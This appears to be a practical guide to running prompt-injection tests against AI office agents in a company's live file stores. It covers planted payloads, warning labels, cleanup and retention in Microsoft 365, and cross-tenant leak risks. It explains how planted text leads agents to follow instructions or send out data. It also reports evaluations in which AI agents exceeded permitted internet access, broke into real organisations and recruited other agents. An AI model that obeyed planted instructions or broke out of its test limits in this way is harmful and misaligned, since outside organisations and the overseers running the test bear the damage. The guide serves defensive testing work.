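Administrators sometimes make mistakes with permissions, so the payload should be as harmless as possible if it reaches the wrong person. In June, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security companies and testing laboratories, circulated a draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026). The draft recommended invented secrets and markers instead of real credentials, and destinations that the tester controls. AMTSO was writing for laboratories that test security products and advised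 against using live user accounts at all. Invented secrets and controlled destinations are even more useful in a live store, where a mistake affects real people.

The payload should ask for the mildest action that answers the tester's question. To test whether the agent follows planted instructions, she can have it add a marker to its answer. To test whether it will use a tool without the user asking, she can have it open a second harmless file. She should have it send a message only if she is testing sending itself, and the message should go to a testers' mailbox inside the organisation. An internal message won't show whether the company blocks suspicious email to outsiders, so she should test that in a replica.

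If the payload is meant to extract data, it should specify one invented secret, such as a fake account number in another restricted file. A payload written to extract whatever is most sensitive could cause the agent to return a real document.

An invented secret can also act as an alarm. Bowen and colleagues' decoys contained logins that gave access to nothing valuable, and their system sent an alert when someone used one. When they tried this on computers set up to attract attackers, five of the first 20 visitors set off an alert. A fake login in a planted document could reveal that the text had reached someone who shouldn't have it, but only if that person tried to log in.

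The rest of the document should do no harm if a real user believes it. It can describe a fictional team's stay at the Hotel Marrowby, but it should leave out any total that someone might copy into a forecast. Måløy's demonstration, in which Copilot halved the figures in a report, would be a bad choice for a live store because the harm comes from somebody trusting the result.

The payload should never tell the agent to copy text into another file, save something to memory or wait for a later conversation. These effects can outlast the test, and testers can study them in a replica instead. An administrator should also switch off memory on the test accounts in case the agent saves something without being told to.

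The planted document should have a visible label at the top, even if the payload is hidden and whether or not the company has told staff about the test. The label should tell anyone who opens the document not to use its contents and to call the security desk at the number in the staff directory. The label shouldn't include a phone number, since an attacker could put their own number on a similar label.

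The agent also reads the label, and any mention of a security test may make it resist a payload that it would otherwise obey. A plainer label could mark the document as a draft, warn people not to use its figures, and direct questions to the named desk. The tester can try the document in a replica with and without the label. If the agent obeys in 30 out of 100 runs without the label and 10 out of 100 with it, the label is affecting the result and needs different wording.

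Decoy researchers also used beacons, which report when someone opens a document. For Word files, Bowen and colleagues used a remote image that loads when the file opens. A beacon that reports to a server inside the company could alert the tester when a person opens the planted budget. It would probably miss an agent that reads the text from an index, because the agent never opens the file in Word.

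### Why a written condition is weaker than a permission

A tester planting a file in a shared folder can also write a condition into the payload, so that the instruction applies only when the agent is working for a test account. This is a reasonable extra precaution against affecting colleagues, but it shouldn't replace access permissions.

A permission keeps the text from reaching the model, whereas a written condition takes effect only after the model has read the payload, and the model may not follow it. The model may also lack information about whose account it is using, or infer the wrong user from a name in another document. Choi and colleagues found that agents could make a similar mistake about who had sent a message.

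The tester would also be relying on the ability she is testing, because the condition is part of an instruction in a document, and the model may not handle such instructions correctly.

Suppose that the model ignores the condition 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before. With the file open to all 300 staff, the expected number of colleagues' agents that act on the payload is

6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.18

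The payload would still have about a 16% chance of acting on at least one bystander, though that is much better than 83%. To show with 95% confidence that the model ignores the condition less than 1% of the time, the tester would need 299 runs in a replica without a failure, and she would have to repeat them whenever the vendor changed the model.

Even if the condition works perfectly, colleagues' agents would still read the file six times on average, and its invented facts could still appear in their summaries. The condition also makes the payload less like a real attack, because an attacker would usually be happy for the attack to work on anyone.

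### Is there an EICAR file for prompt injection?

Antivirus users have long had a safe way to check that their software works. The European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR) offers a harmless 68-character file that most antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a virus. If someone runs it, it only displays a short message containing its name. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to check the smoke detector. According to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), the file's creators wanted something that a help desk could read out over the telephone.

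The file works because scanners recognise those exact characters, so it shows that a scanner is switched on. AMTSO stresses that it doesn't prove the scanner can detect real viruses. A prompt injection test has to find out whether text can persuade a model, and no single text can show that. Vendors could also train their models to resist a standard payload, and an agent could then pass the test and still be vulnerable to different wording.

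A company could still use a standard string for a narrower test. If vendors of injection filters agreed to recognise the string, the company could put it in a live folder to check that the filter inspects that folder and that the alert reaches the security team, without the agent having to obey anything. AMTSO's June draft left for future work the question of whether anyone could safely publish standard payloads.

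The closest equivalent may be HOL's *Canary Commons*, a public set of 100 test cases. Each contains an instruction to do something harmless, such as repeat a marker or send it to a reserved web address that can't receive anything. The agent passes if it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task. HOL designed the cases for isolated test environments and acknowledges that passing them doesn't prove a system is secure.

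These test cases would need changes before anyone used them in a company's files. Most cover software development, including documentation, code changes and installation instructions, and none of the six categories is for email or chat. About one in six would have the agent save the marker to memory or to its standing instructions, which a payload in a live store should never do. About a fifth of the cases are reserved for final testing, but those are public too, so a vendor could train on them.

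Harmless test strings can also disrupt people's work. Some scanners lock the EICAR test file so firmly that users write to EICAR because they can't delete it. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette described how a string Anthropic provided for testing refusals could stop Claude from answering if it appeared in a retrieved document. Anthropic had patched this by May 2026. A tester who plants a similar string in a shared folder could break her colleagues' AI summaries, so she should restrict access to it as she would for a payload.

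Attackers can imitate test files too. The malware Bat/Bwg.a@MM began with the EICAR characters, and many antivirus products reported it as the harmless test file. EICAR and the antivirus industry responded with a stricter definition that limits the file to 128 characters. Attackers could likewise copy the label on a planted document if employees learned that it meant a harmless test. The label should therefore always tell employees to call the security desk, which can check the file against its own list of planted documents.

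## Can cleanup be guaranteed?

Testers can't guarantee that they have removed every copy of a file they planted, because a company's systems keep some copies on purpose and people make others without telling anyone. They can delete the original and check that it has gone from its folder, but even that deletion is less certain than RAMPART's documentation suggests.

### What RAMPART guarantees

Microsoft's *Attacks* lists cleanup as a step in every test and describes it as "guaranteed, even on failure". According to Microsoft's *API Reference — Attacks*, RAMPART does this with a Python feature called an exit stack. When a test plants something, Python adds the matching removal step to a list. It runs the listed steps when the test ends, even if the test ends because of an error, such as the agent's service going down mid-conversation.

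The list exists only in the running program's memory. If the tester's laptop loses power or someone forces the program to close, the list is lost and the planted file stays where it is. A program that waits a day for the index has to keep running all that time. Microsoft intends RAMPART for automated testing, though, and the servers that run such tests often stop jobs that exceed a time limit.

A failure at the start of the test can also prevent cleanup, because Python adds the removal step only after the planting step succeeds. If OneDrive accepts an upload but the connection drops before the reply arrives, RAMPART reports an error and never tries to delete the file.

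The removal step can also run and fail, perhaps because the program's login has expired. Microsoft's *Extending RAMPART* says the removal step must not raise an error, because that could hide an earlier one. According to Microsoft's *API Reference — Core Protocols*, RAMPART also converts any uncaught error into an "error" verdict, so a failed deletion could replace the finding that the agent had emailed out the payroll. Developers should therefore catch the failure and log it. But then a test can return a "safe" verdict while the payload is still in the folder, and the tester won't know unless she reads the log.

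In practice, RAMPART guarantees only that it will try to remove the file if the planting succeeded and the program is still running. That is enough in a replica, which testers can reset. In a live store, small failure rates add up because each repeated trial plants its own file. If 1% of runs leave a file behind, the chance that at least one of 59 runs leaves one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁹, or about 45%.

### When restoring a file destroys someone's work

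The Microsoft sample code described earlier puts the payload in an existing file and restores the original text at the end. Developers often copy samples, even though this one isn't a finished tool. The project's download page, Microsoft's *RAMPART*, still listed version 0.1.0 as the only release on 22 November 2026.

The sample never checks whether anyone has edited the file during the test. Suppose the test at the invented firm reads the travel budget at 10:00 and replaces it with a copy that also contains the payload. At 10:04 an accountant adds £3,200 for a trip to Leeds and saves the file. At 10:10 the test restores the text from 10:00, which deletes her entry without warning her or the tester.

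She could also put the payload back by accident. If she opens the file at 10:04 and saves it at 10:15, an editor that saves the whole file will overwrite the restored budget with the version that contains the payload. RAMPART won't remove it, because the test ended at 10:10.

Two tests that use the same file can cause a similar problem. The first test saves a copy of the real budget and writes payload A. The second test saves payload A as the "original" and writes payload B. If the first test finishes first, it restores the real budget, and then the second test restores payload A. Payload A stays in the budget file indefinitely, even though both tests have completed their cleanup.

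The sample may also fail to clean up a file that didn't exist before the test, because on exit it restores the original only if it was able to read one. Some storage software reports an error when a program tries to read a missing file, which stops the test before it plants anything. Other software returns an empty value, so the sample creates the file, has no original to restore on exit, and leaves the payload there.

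A developer can prevent the lost edit by checking the file's version before restoring it. Graph, the interface programs use to access Microsoft 365 data, has a similar check for removing someone's access to a file. According to Microsoft, a program can send the last version tag it received, and Graph rejects the request if the tag no longer matches. With the same check, the test would not overwrite the accountant's £3,200, but the payload would stay in the budget until someone removed it by hand. Testers can avoid both problems by planting only new files with unique names.

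### What happens to a deleted file in Microsoft 365

RAMPART's OneDrive surface deletes a file with Microsoft's ordinary delete command, which sends it to the recycle bin. According to Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin*, the file normally stays there for 93 days. If someone empties the bin, the file spends the rest of the 93 days in a second-stage bin that only administrators can open. Microsoft then keeps backups for another 14 days, but it can use them only to restore a whole site collection, not a single file. If a planted document is deleted on 1 March, someone could therefore restore it from the bin until 2 June, and Microsoft could restore it with the rest of the site collection until 16 June. Companies that use the separate Microsoft 365 Backup service may keep the document longer.

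The recycle bin isn't indexed, so an agent shouldn't find the file by searching. The main risk is that someone restores it, perhaps thinking a colleague deleted a budget by mistake. Microsoft's *Create holds in eDiscovery* confirms that compliance searches can't find files in the bin either, so a tester who searches for her marker and gets no results still has to check the bin.

She can skip the bin by using Microsoft's permanent-delete command for files. Microsoft has also released equivalents for email and calendar events (Microsoft, 2025). The file command may not always work. In *Graph API permanentDelete sends files to the SharePoint recycle bin*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Belizón reported that about 20 of roughly 300,000 permanently deleted files had ended up in the bin. Microsoft's support staff couldn't reproduce the problem, and this is only one user's report, but checking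 the bin takes only a minute.

Google Drive's ordinary delete command, by contrast, skips the trash. On a shared drive, only an organiser of the parent folder can use it, so a test account might be able to plant a file that it can't permanently delete. Testers should try the deletion with a harmless file first.

**Earlier versions.** SharePoint keeps at least 500 major versions of each file by default, according to Microsoft's *Learn about retention for SharePoint and OneDrive*. If a tester adds the payload to a harmless placeholder just before the test and removes it afterwards, the payload stays in the version history, and a colleague could restore it. The tester should instead delete the whole file after the test, although anyone who restores it from the bin will also restore all its versions.

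Many companies have to keep records for a fixed period. When someone deletes a file covered by a retention policy, SharePoint puts a copy in the Preservation Hold library, which most people can't see. Users can't delete the copy by hand, and the permanent-delete command doesn't override the policy. With a five-year policy, a planted document could survive for about five years and three months, because it goes through the second-stage recycle bin afterwards. Even if the retention period has already expired, the copy can spend up to 37 days in the library and 93 in the bin, 130 days in total.

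A successful test can itself create a retained copy. Some companies automatically retain files that Copilot refers to in its answers, and Microsoft typically stores the copy within an hour. Microsoft also has a preview feature that keeps deleted files for 120 days if the person who deleted them has been flagged as an insider risk. A tester who uploads odd files, makes an agent send data away and then deletes the evidence could plausibly be flagged.

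A company involved in a lawsuit or investigation may have to place a legal hold on certain accounts and sites to preserve everything in them. The hold suspends permanent deletion until an administrator releases it, so nobody can say in advance how long a document planted there will last.

Administrators can use priority cleanup to override retention policies and holds. According to Microsoft's *Override holds to clean up files for Copilot and reclaim storage*, a second administrator must review the request, and an eDiscovery administrator must also approve it if a legal hold applies. The policy can take seven days to start, and deletion can take another seven, after which the file goes to the second-stage recycle bin. The process doesn't work on formal records or on copies that investigators have already collected. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Purview Priority Cleanup Expands to SharePoint and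 OneDrive* (2025) reports that it also requires Microsoft's E5 licences.

A newer option deletes the file permanently. Microsoft's *Hard delete OneDrive and SharePoint files with priority cleanup workflow* (2026) scheduled its general release to begin in early December 2026 and finish by mid-January 2027. Permanent deletion may help if a payload ends up somewhere dangerous, but it's a poor choice for routine cleanup. A company that overrides a legal hold to delete its own test file may have to justify the deletion in court. Before planting anything, the tester should find out which policies and holds cover the folder, and choose another folder if they are unacceptable.

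### Finding the derived copies

Some derived copies are easy to find after the planted document has gone, and the tester should keep others on purpose.

| Derived copy | How it arises | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Summaries and chat logs** | The agent repeats planted text in an answer | Delete the test accounts' conversations, and check whether a retention policy keeps them |
| **Forwarded mail and pasted text** | A person or an agent passes on an answer | Search mailboxes and shared files, then ask the people concerned to delete or correct the text |
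| **Agent memory** | The agent saves something it has read | Inspect the saved memories and delete any that came from the test |
| **Caches** | Software keeps a recent file or answer so that it can reuse it | Clear the cache or wait for it to expire, then ask the same question again |
| **Vector databases** | Indexing software splits the file into passages and stores a vector for each | Look for every entry that carries the file's ID, since one file can produce dozens |
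| **Security logs** | Monitoring software records the request and the agent's actions | Keep the logs, restrict access to them, and make sure no agent can read them |

Chat logs can remain after a conversation is deleted. If a retention policy covers Copilot, Microsoft keeps deleted messages in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can still find them.

Many vector databases mark an entry as deleted immediately but erase the data later. The agent can no longer retrieve the passage, which is enough to protect colleagues. But the text may still be on the disk or in the database's own backups, so the agent's failure to find it doesn't prove that it has been erased. If the software fails to delete one passage out of 20, the agent may still retrieve that passage, and it could be the one with the payload. A complaint from an Azure user who kept getting answers from a deleted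 document shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often.

The number of derived copies depends mostly on how many people could open the planted document. In the earlier example, a file open to 300 finance staff was retrieved six times in three days, which could leave planted text in six chat logs. If staff forward one in five of those answers by email, each to five people, there will be another six copies in mailboxes on average, and the testers won't know which mailboxes. If only two test accounts can open the file, almost all the copies will be in those accounts. Restricting access is therefore also the best way to make cleanup manageable.

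Testers search for the remaining copies with their marker, a random string, but a summary may leave it out. They can use a replica to measure how often this happens. Suppose the agent summarises the planted document 50 times, and the string appears in ten summaries while an invented hotel name appears in 40. If the live store holds three derived copies and the same rates apply independently, a search for the string will miss all three 51% of the time (0.8³), compared with 0.8% for the hotel name (0.2³). Testers should still search for both, because the string is better for finding exact copies.

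The search can also create copies. If an investigator adds the results to an eDiscovery review set, priority cleanup can't remove them, and they remain until an administrator deletes the whole case. The tester should record where each copy is and leave the copied text out of her notes.

Some test services are designed to avoid creating copies. Microsoft doesn't log the Foundry tests mentioned earlier, which it calls transient runs, and its AI Red Teaming Agent removes the hostile inputs from the results that developers see. But the sample code in Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* saves the output to a file on the tester's computer, which may leave a copy to clean up.

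Transient runs suit replicas with invented data. In a live store, the company needs to keep some of the logs, because they may be the only way to find out which colleagues' agents retrieved the payload. Deleting them would make the cleanup look more complete, but it would also remove the evidence needed to check it.

### A register and a separate removal job

The company needs a cleanup procedure that still works if the test program crashes. The procedure starts with a register of everything the testers intend to plant. Before each upload, the tester records the payload's ID, its markers, the exact folder and filename, the account she will use, any retention policies that apply and an expiry time. She adds the item ID afterwards. If the upload succeeds but the reply is lost, the register still shows where to look.

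RAMPART's own log may disappear along with the machine that ran the test, so the register should be kept on a different system. It should also be somewhere no agent indexes, or an employee's agent could read the list of payloads.

A separate removal job, running on another machine, then checks the register every 15 minutes. For each expired entry, it should:

1. Find the file by its item ID, or by its folder and filename if there is no ID.
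2. Check that the file contains the registered marker, so that it doesn't delete a colleague's document with the same name.
3. Delete the file, then try to find it again. If the test program has already removed it, count that as a success.
4. Alert the owner if the file is still there, or if its contents have changed since the tester planted it.

If the cleanup job signs in as an application rather than a person, the narrowest permission Microsoft lists for permanent deletion covers files across the whole organisation. A bug in the job could then do far more damage than a forgotten payload. It is safer for the job to sign in as the test account that owns the folder, with access only to that account's files.

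If the test program fails to remove a file 1% of the time and the removal job independently fails 1% of the time, both will fail for one file in 10,000. But the failures may have a common cause, such as an outage or an expired password. If one in ten of the program's failures also stops the job, the combined rate rises to about one in 900. Separate credentials help, and so does running the job again every 15 minutes.

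The file should expire soon after the planned end of the test. If it expires at 17:00, a crash at 9:05 leaves it in the folder until about 17:15, and the index may take longer to drop it. But if the test overruns, the job could delete the file before the last few requests, and the tester would record false passes. RAMPART should check the expiry time before each request and stop if the file has expired.

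The tester can test the whole procedure without a payload by planting a harmless control document, forcing the test program to close, and checking whether the job removes the document. She should also have the job send a daily message, so that someone notices if it stops running.

The cleanup owner should be a named person with a deputy, because a shared mailbox is easy to ignore. The owner receives the alerts, arranges the marker searches and decides what to do about any copies found. For example, if an accountant has included an invented hotel stay in a forecast, the owner should ask her to correct the figure, because deleting her forecast would be worse than the original problem.

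The first search should run once the index no longer returns the file, and the second a week later, to catch text that people have since pasted into reports. If the payload could copy itself, a week is not enough, which is another reason to keep such payloads out of the live store. The owner should keep the entry open until the recycle bin and backups have expired, which for the file deleted on 1 March is 16 June.

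### What testers can claim afterwards

A tester cannot support the claim that everything has been removed, because a colleague may have taken a screenshot or saved the file on a laptop. The tester can make four narrower claims, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| **Source deleted** | The file's ID and address no longer work, and the tester has checked the recycle bin | The file may be in a backup or a hidden retention area |
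| **Index clear** | Questions that reliably found the file now miss it repeatedly, over at least one full indexing cycle | The agent may have saved the text in its memory, or a colleague may have a copy |
| **Known copies removed** | The owner has dealt with every copy in the logs and marker searches, and has checked each one again | Reworded copies may have escaped the search |
| **Retained copies listed** | The register shows where each remaining copy is, why the company keeps it, who can open it and when it should expire | A new legal hold could extend the date |

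A tester may be able to make only some of these claims. If a five-year retention policy covers the folder, she can truthfully say that she deleted the source and cleared the index, but a copy of the payload will exist for years. Her cleanup statement might read: "We deleted the file on 1 March. By 3 March the agent could no longer find it. We found and removed four chat logs and one email. One copy remains in the retention library until 2032, and only compliance staff can open it."

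## Can the test be kept inside one organisation?

A tester can close the ordinary routes a planted document could take out of her company, such as guest accounts and shared folders. She can't rule out a fault in the cloud provider's own systems, and since 2025 several such faults have exposed one customer's data to others. The agent can also leak the document's text outside the company if it can browse the web or send messages.

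### How a provider keeps its customers apart

Microsoft 365 keeps many customers' data on the same storage and processes it on the same computers. To keep the data apart, Microsoft tags each customer's data with a unique identifier and encrypts it with that customer's own keys. Each customer also has a separate search index, which should keep one customer's searches from returning another's documents.

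Copilot's permission check adds a further barrier, which Microsoft says helps prevent leaks between tenants as well as between colleagues.

Encryption protects a document from someone who gets hold of the stored data without the key. But the service has to decrypt the document to answer a legitimate request, and if it misidentifies the customer making a request, it can decrypt the document for the wrong one. Isolation therefore depends on the service identifying the customer correctly every time.

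### Ways out that need no flaw

A guest account lets someone from one organisation work inside another's tenant. *One Token to rule them all*, security researcher dirkjanm's account of a flaw in Microsoft's sign-in system, reports that most tenants have guests from several other organisations. Suppose 12 of the 300 people who can read the invented firm's finance site are guests, and each has a 2% chance of downloading the folder each day. Over a three-day exposure window, the chance that at least one copy leaves the firm is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%.

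Support tickets also connect companies. Willison (2025) highlighted a demonstration by the security firm Cato against Atlassian, whose software many companies use to handle tickets. An outsider submits a ticket containing a payload, and an employee's agent reads it with the employee's permissions. The agent can then copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can see it. A tester who plants text in a real customer's ticket could therefore cause the agent to send that customer confidential data.

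A connector can give another vendor access to the store. In August 2025, Salesforce (2025) warned of unusual activity involving Drift, a Salesloft app that individual customers had installed. Separation between Salesforce customers does little to protect data that a customer has let an outside app access.

The text may also travel beyond the AI vendor that processes it. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. The prompts contained unique web addresses and decoy credentials, and third parties later visited some of the addresses and used some of the credentials. Dragos found evidence of compromised providers and of marketplace companies reading customers' prompts without authorisation. So if someone uses decoy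 credentials from a planted document, the tester can't assume that a colleague opened the file.

| Route | How planted text gets out | What the tester does before planting it |
|---|---|---|
| **Guest accounts** | A guest saves the file in her own firm's tenant | Remove guests from the folder and from any group that can open it |
| **Shared folders and channels** | A partner's staff, and perhaps their agents, can read it | Choose a folder or channel with no outside members |
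| **Mail forwarding** | A rule sends the planted email to an outside address | Check the mailbox's forwarding rules and switch them off |
| **Connectors** | Another vendor copies the file into its own index | List every connector that reads the folder, and exclude the folder from each |
| **Browsing and sending** | The agent puts planted text into a web search, a form or a message | Block outgoing traffic except to test addresses |

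Limiting the folder to two test accounts keeps out guests and partners. It may not stop a connector, which often signs in with its own account and can read much more than any one employee.

### When the provider's isolation fails

In May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released a server that let AI agents read customers' work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A bug in Asana's code could show one customer's data to another. UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug appears to have been there from the launch on 1 May until Asana took the server offline on 4 June. Asana notified customers on 16 June. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives an estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed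 another customer's information.

The bug in Asana's MCP server exposed only data that the server's users had permission to see. A planted document would still have been at risk, because a tester gives her test account access to the document and then connects the account to the agent. Another company's agent could have read the payload even if none of the tester's colleagues could open the file. The tester might not have found out for 46 days, and cleanup would have depended on people at other companies following Asana's advice to delete any data that wasn't theirs.

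In July 2025, dirkjanm found a flaw in Entra ID, the Microsoft service that manages accounts and sign-ins. One of its older interfaces failed to check properly which customer's tenant a request came from, so an attacker could have taken over almost any tenant. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) records a severity score of 10 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after dirkjanm reported it and found no abuse in its records. In his write-up, dirkjanm doesn't say how long the flaw had existed.

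That flaw wouldn't have spread a planted document by itself, since an attacker would have had to fetch it. But an attacker with administrator rights could have opened the restricted folder to the whole company, or added payloads that the testers' register didn't list. Reading the directory of users and settings left no logs, so the victim might not have known anyone had read it.

A similar problem emerged in July 2026, when the security firm Wiz disclosed CosmosEscape, a chain of flaws in Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's cloud database service. *Microsoft fixes Cosmos DB flaw after data access risk* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the chain could have let an attacker read and change customers' databases, including private ones. Microsoft fixed it and found no evidence that it had affected customers. SC Media explains that the danger came from a single secret that worked across the whole platform.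 If a company kept its agent's documents in such a database, an attacker could have replaced a harmless test payload with a harmful one. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who pointed out that customers could have done nothing to prevent the flaw.

A much simpler mistake affected tl;dv, an AI meeting notetaker. TIMEWELL reports that nine of its ten data containers were properly protected, but the one holding meeting details was not. Any logged-in user could query records of 181,874 meetings, according to Enterprise DNA's *A "SOC2 compliant" AI meeting-notetaker sat on an unpatched cross-tenant data leak*. A researcher reported the problem on 28 January 2026, and it went unfixed for six months. Users at thousands of other organisations might have been able to read a payload placed in a meeting title.

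Some faults deliver data to people who weren't looking for it. In September 2025, an update to Adobe Analytics put some customers' tracking data into other customers' reports for nearly a day. Aviatrix says about 3–5% of the data collected was affected, and that Adobe advised customers to purge that data from their systems and backups. BeyondMachines reports that a code change at Vanta, which automates security compliance, mixed data between customers' accounts. These faults are the most worrying for a planted document, because an outside agent could read the payload without an attack.

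Other flaws exposed data only if an attacker exploited them. The Hacker News' *New "LeakyLooker" Flaws in Google Looker Studio Could Enable Cross-Tenant SQL Queries* (2026) covers nine that Google has fixed, with no evidence of real attacks. Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant Data Leak with Custom Dashboard* describes another, in a feature for sharing dashboards between tenants. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (September 2026) lists a similar problem in Atlassian's AI assistant. That entry came from a Reddit post, so the problem is not established, but a company has reason to ask Atlassian about it.

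A short test is unlikely to coincide with a fault like Asana's. Suppose a service has one 34-day fault every five years. The chance that a three-day exposure window overlaps it is about (34 + 3)/1,826, or 2%. With a 32-day window, it is about 3.6%. The chance that the fault also shows the planted document to someone outside is lower still. We don't know how often these faults occur, because customers learn only about the ones that someone finds and discloses.

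### Evaluations that reached real organisations

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. Unlike in a planted-document test, the evaluators had asked the models to carry out cyberattacks in test environments, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The cases are still good evidence of what happens when a test goes beyond its limits, and of who notices.

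Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It reported that an autonomous agent had broken into part of the company's production systems and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know that the agent came from somebody's test. It had rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

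OpenAI ran the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that an internal alert on 19 July led the company's staff to connect the two events the next day. One of its teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related incident in early July didn't know how serious the problem was. OpenAI also hadn't switched on its system for monitoring models' reasoning for these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

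OpenAI has since tightened its isolation and written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company testing one agent in a live store can be stricter and pause immediately, since it loses very little by delaying the test.

Ordinary office agents are probably much less likely to break out like this. OpenAI reran similar tests with the software and system prompt that its customers use, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Switching off an agent's safeguards to make a payload work removes that protection, which is a good reason to keep such experiments out of the live store.

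After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained access to three real organisations in six of those runs. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed.

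Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they were offline, so they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports a similar incident at Meta, and Irregular said the cause was the same, according to Shepparton News. A company that hires outside testers should check for itself what the test machines can connect to, rather than rely on the testers' assurance or the agent's instructions.

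One of the fictional companies in Anthropic's tests shared its name with a real website. A planted document can create the same problem on a smaller scale. Before uploading a budget that mentions an invented supplier, the tester should check that no real business uses the supplier's name, web address or email domain.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation that the institute (AISI) ran 122 times in July 2026, using agents it had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

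Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but the rate varied greatly between models. Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, which is 21% of the 43 runs in which AISI used that model. The other used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 3% of that model's 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible. We can therefore infer little about other tests from the 8% figure.

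AISI's agents also left text behind. One posted public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found its instructions and reused the accounts it had left. An agent under test can therefore plant documents that aren't in any register. AISI worked with GitHub, where this happened, to remove the leftover material and notify the affected users.

AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the alert came from its general security monitoring after the agents had been active for up to three days. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an action during a run, and it requires evaluators to justify internet access each time. It also checks that the agent can solve the task in the intended way. A tester can do the same in a live store by blocking outside addresses, having someone watch the agent's tool calls, and choosing an ordinary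 request that the agent can complete.

Testers can't count on outsiders to tell them when something has gone wrong. The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (October 2026) reported a warning from India's national cybersecurity agency. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026) reported that the affected companies hadn't detected the access and that the model providers disclosed it voluntarily.

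Outsiders who do notice will reasonably assume they are under attack. On 30 October, five days after the first confirmed access, WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, found that someone was taking customer records from an internal sales tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), a researcher later came forward and explained that the intruder was an AI agent he had been testing. The label on a planted document should therefore work for outsiders too. A number in the staff directory is no use to them, so the label should name the company and direct them to the security contact on its public website.

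### What cloud providers let customers test

Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have broadly similar rules for customers who test their own cloud systems. The terms described here are from 2025, so a tester should check the current versions before starting.

In June 2017, Microsoft stopped requiring customers to give notice before penetration testing their own Azure resources. Its rules forbid testing another customer's systems or accessing data that isn't wholly the tester's own, and encourage testers to create trial tenants to demonstrate access from one tenant to another. Google Cloud doesn't require notice either, as long as the tests affect only the customer's own projects. AWS publishes a list of services that customers can test without approval, but they need to ask about other services and some kinds of simulated attack.

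These rules mainly concern scans and software exploits. Microsoft's agent reads a payload planted in a SharePoint file, so separate terms on the use of AI may apply even though the payload doesn't attack Microsoft's servers. Salesforce and Slack are finished applications in which the customer controls little besides its own data and settings. Before planting anything in either one, the tester should ask the vendor in writing whether its current terms allow it, whether it wants notice, and whom to call if another customer's data appears. Although Salesforce owns Slack, permission to test Salesforce may not cover Slack.

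Notifying the provider can be useful even when the rules don't require it. A provider that mistakes the test for a real attack might suspend the test account, and the agent's lack of response could then look like a pass. The tester also needs the company's own authorisation, whether or not the provider's permission is required.

If another customer's data appears during a test, the tester should stop the run and open nothing further. She should note the time and the request that produced the data, then tell her security lead and the provider. dirkjanm handled his discovery in much the same way. He checked it only in test tenants he was allowed to use and reported it the same day, and the next day Microsoft asked him to stop testing. The tester should ask the provider before she deletes the other customer's data, because her copy may help show what happened. Until the provider replies, she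 should restrict access to the saved conversation, which may also contain the data.

### Is a separate test tenant enough?

A test tenant is a replica inside the real cloud service. It has its own accounts, mailboxes, shared sites, index and administrator settings, and it runs the provider's real agent.

The test tenant still shares the provider's storage, computers and sign-in system with other customers. The Entra flaw could have exposed it as easily as the company's main tenant. But the budgets an intruder found there would have been invented, and a leaked payload would have carried no confidential data.

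The company can undo much of this separation by accident. If an engineer copies a connector from the main tenant along with its credentials, the test agent can read the live store and perhaps write to it. Files can also get out if employees have guest accounts in the test tenant. The test tenant should have its own credentials for everything. To check for leaks, the tester can put a harmless control document in each tenant and confirm that neither tenant's agent can find the document in the other.

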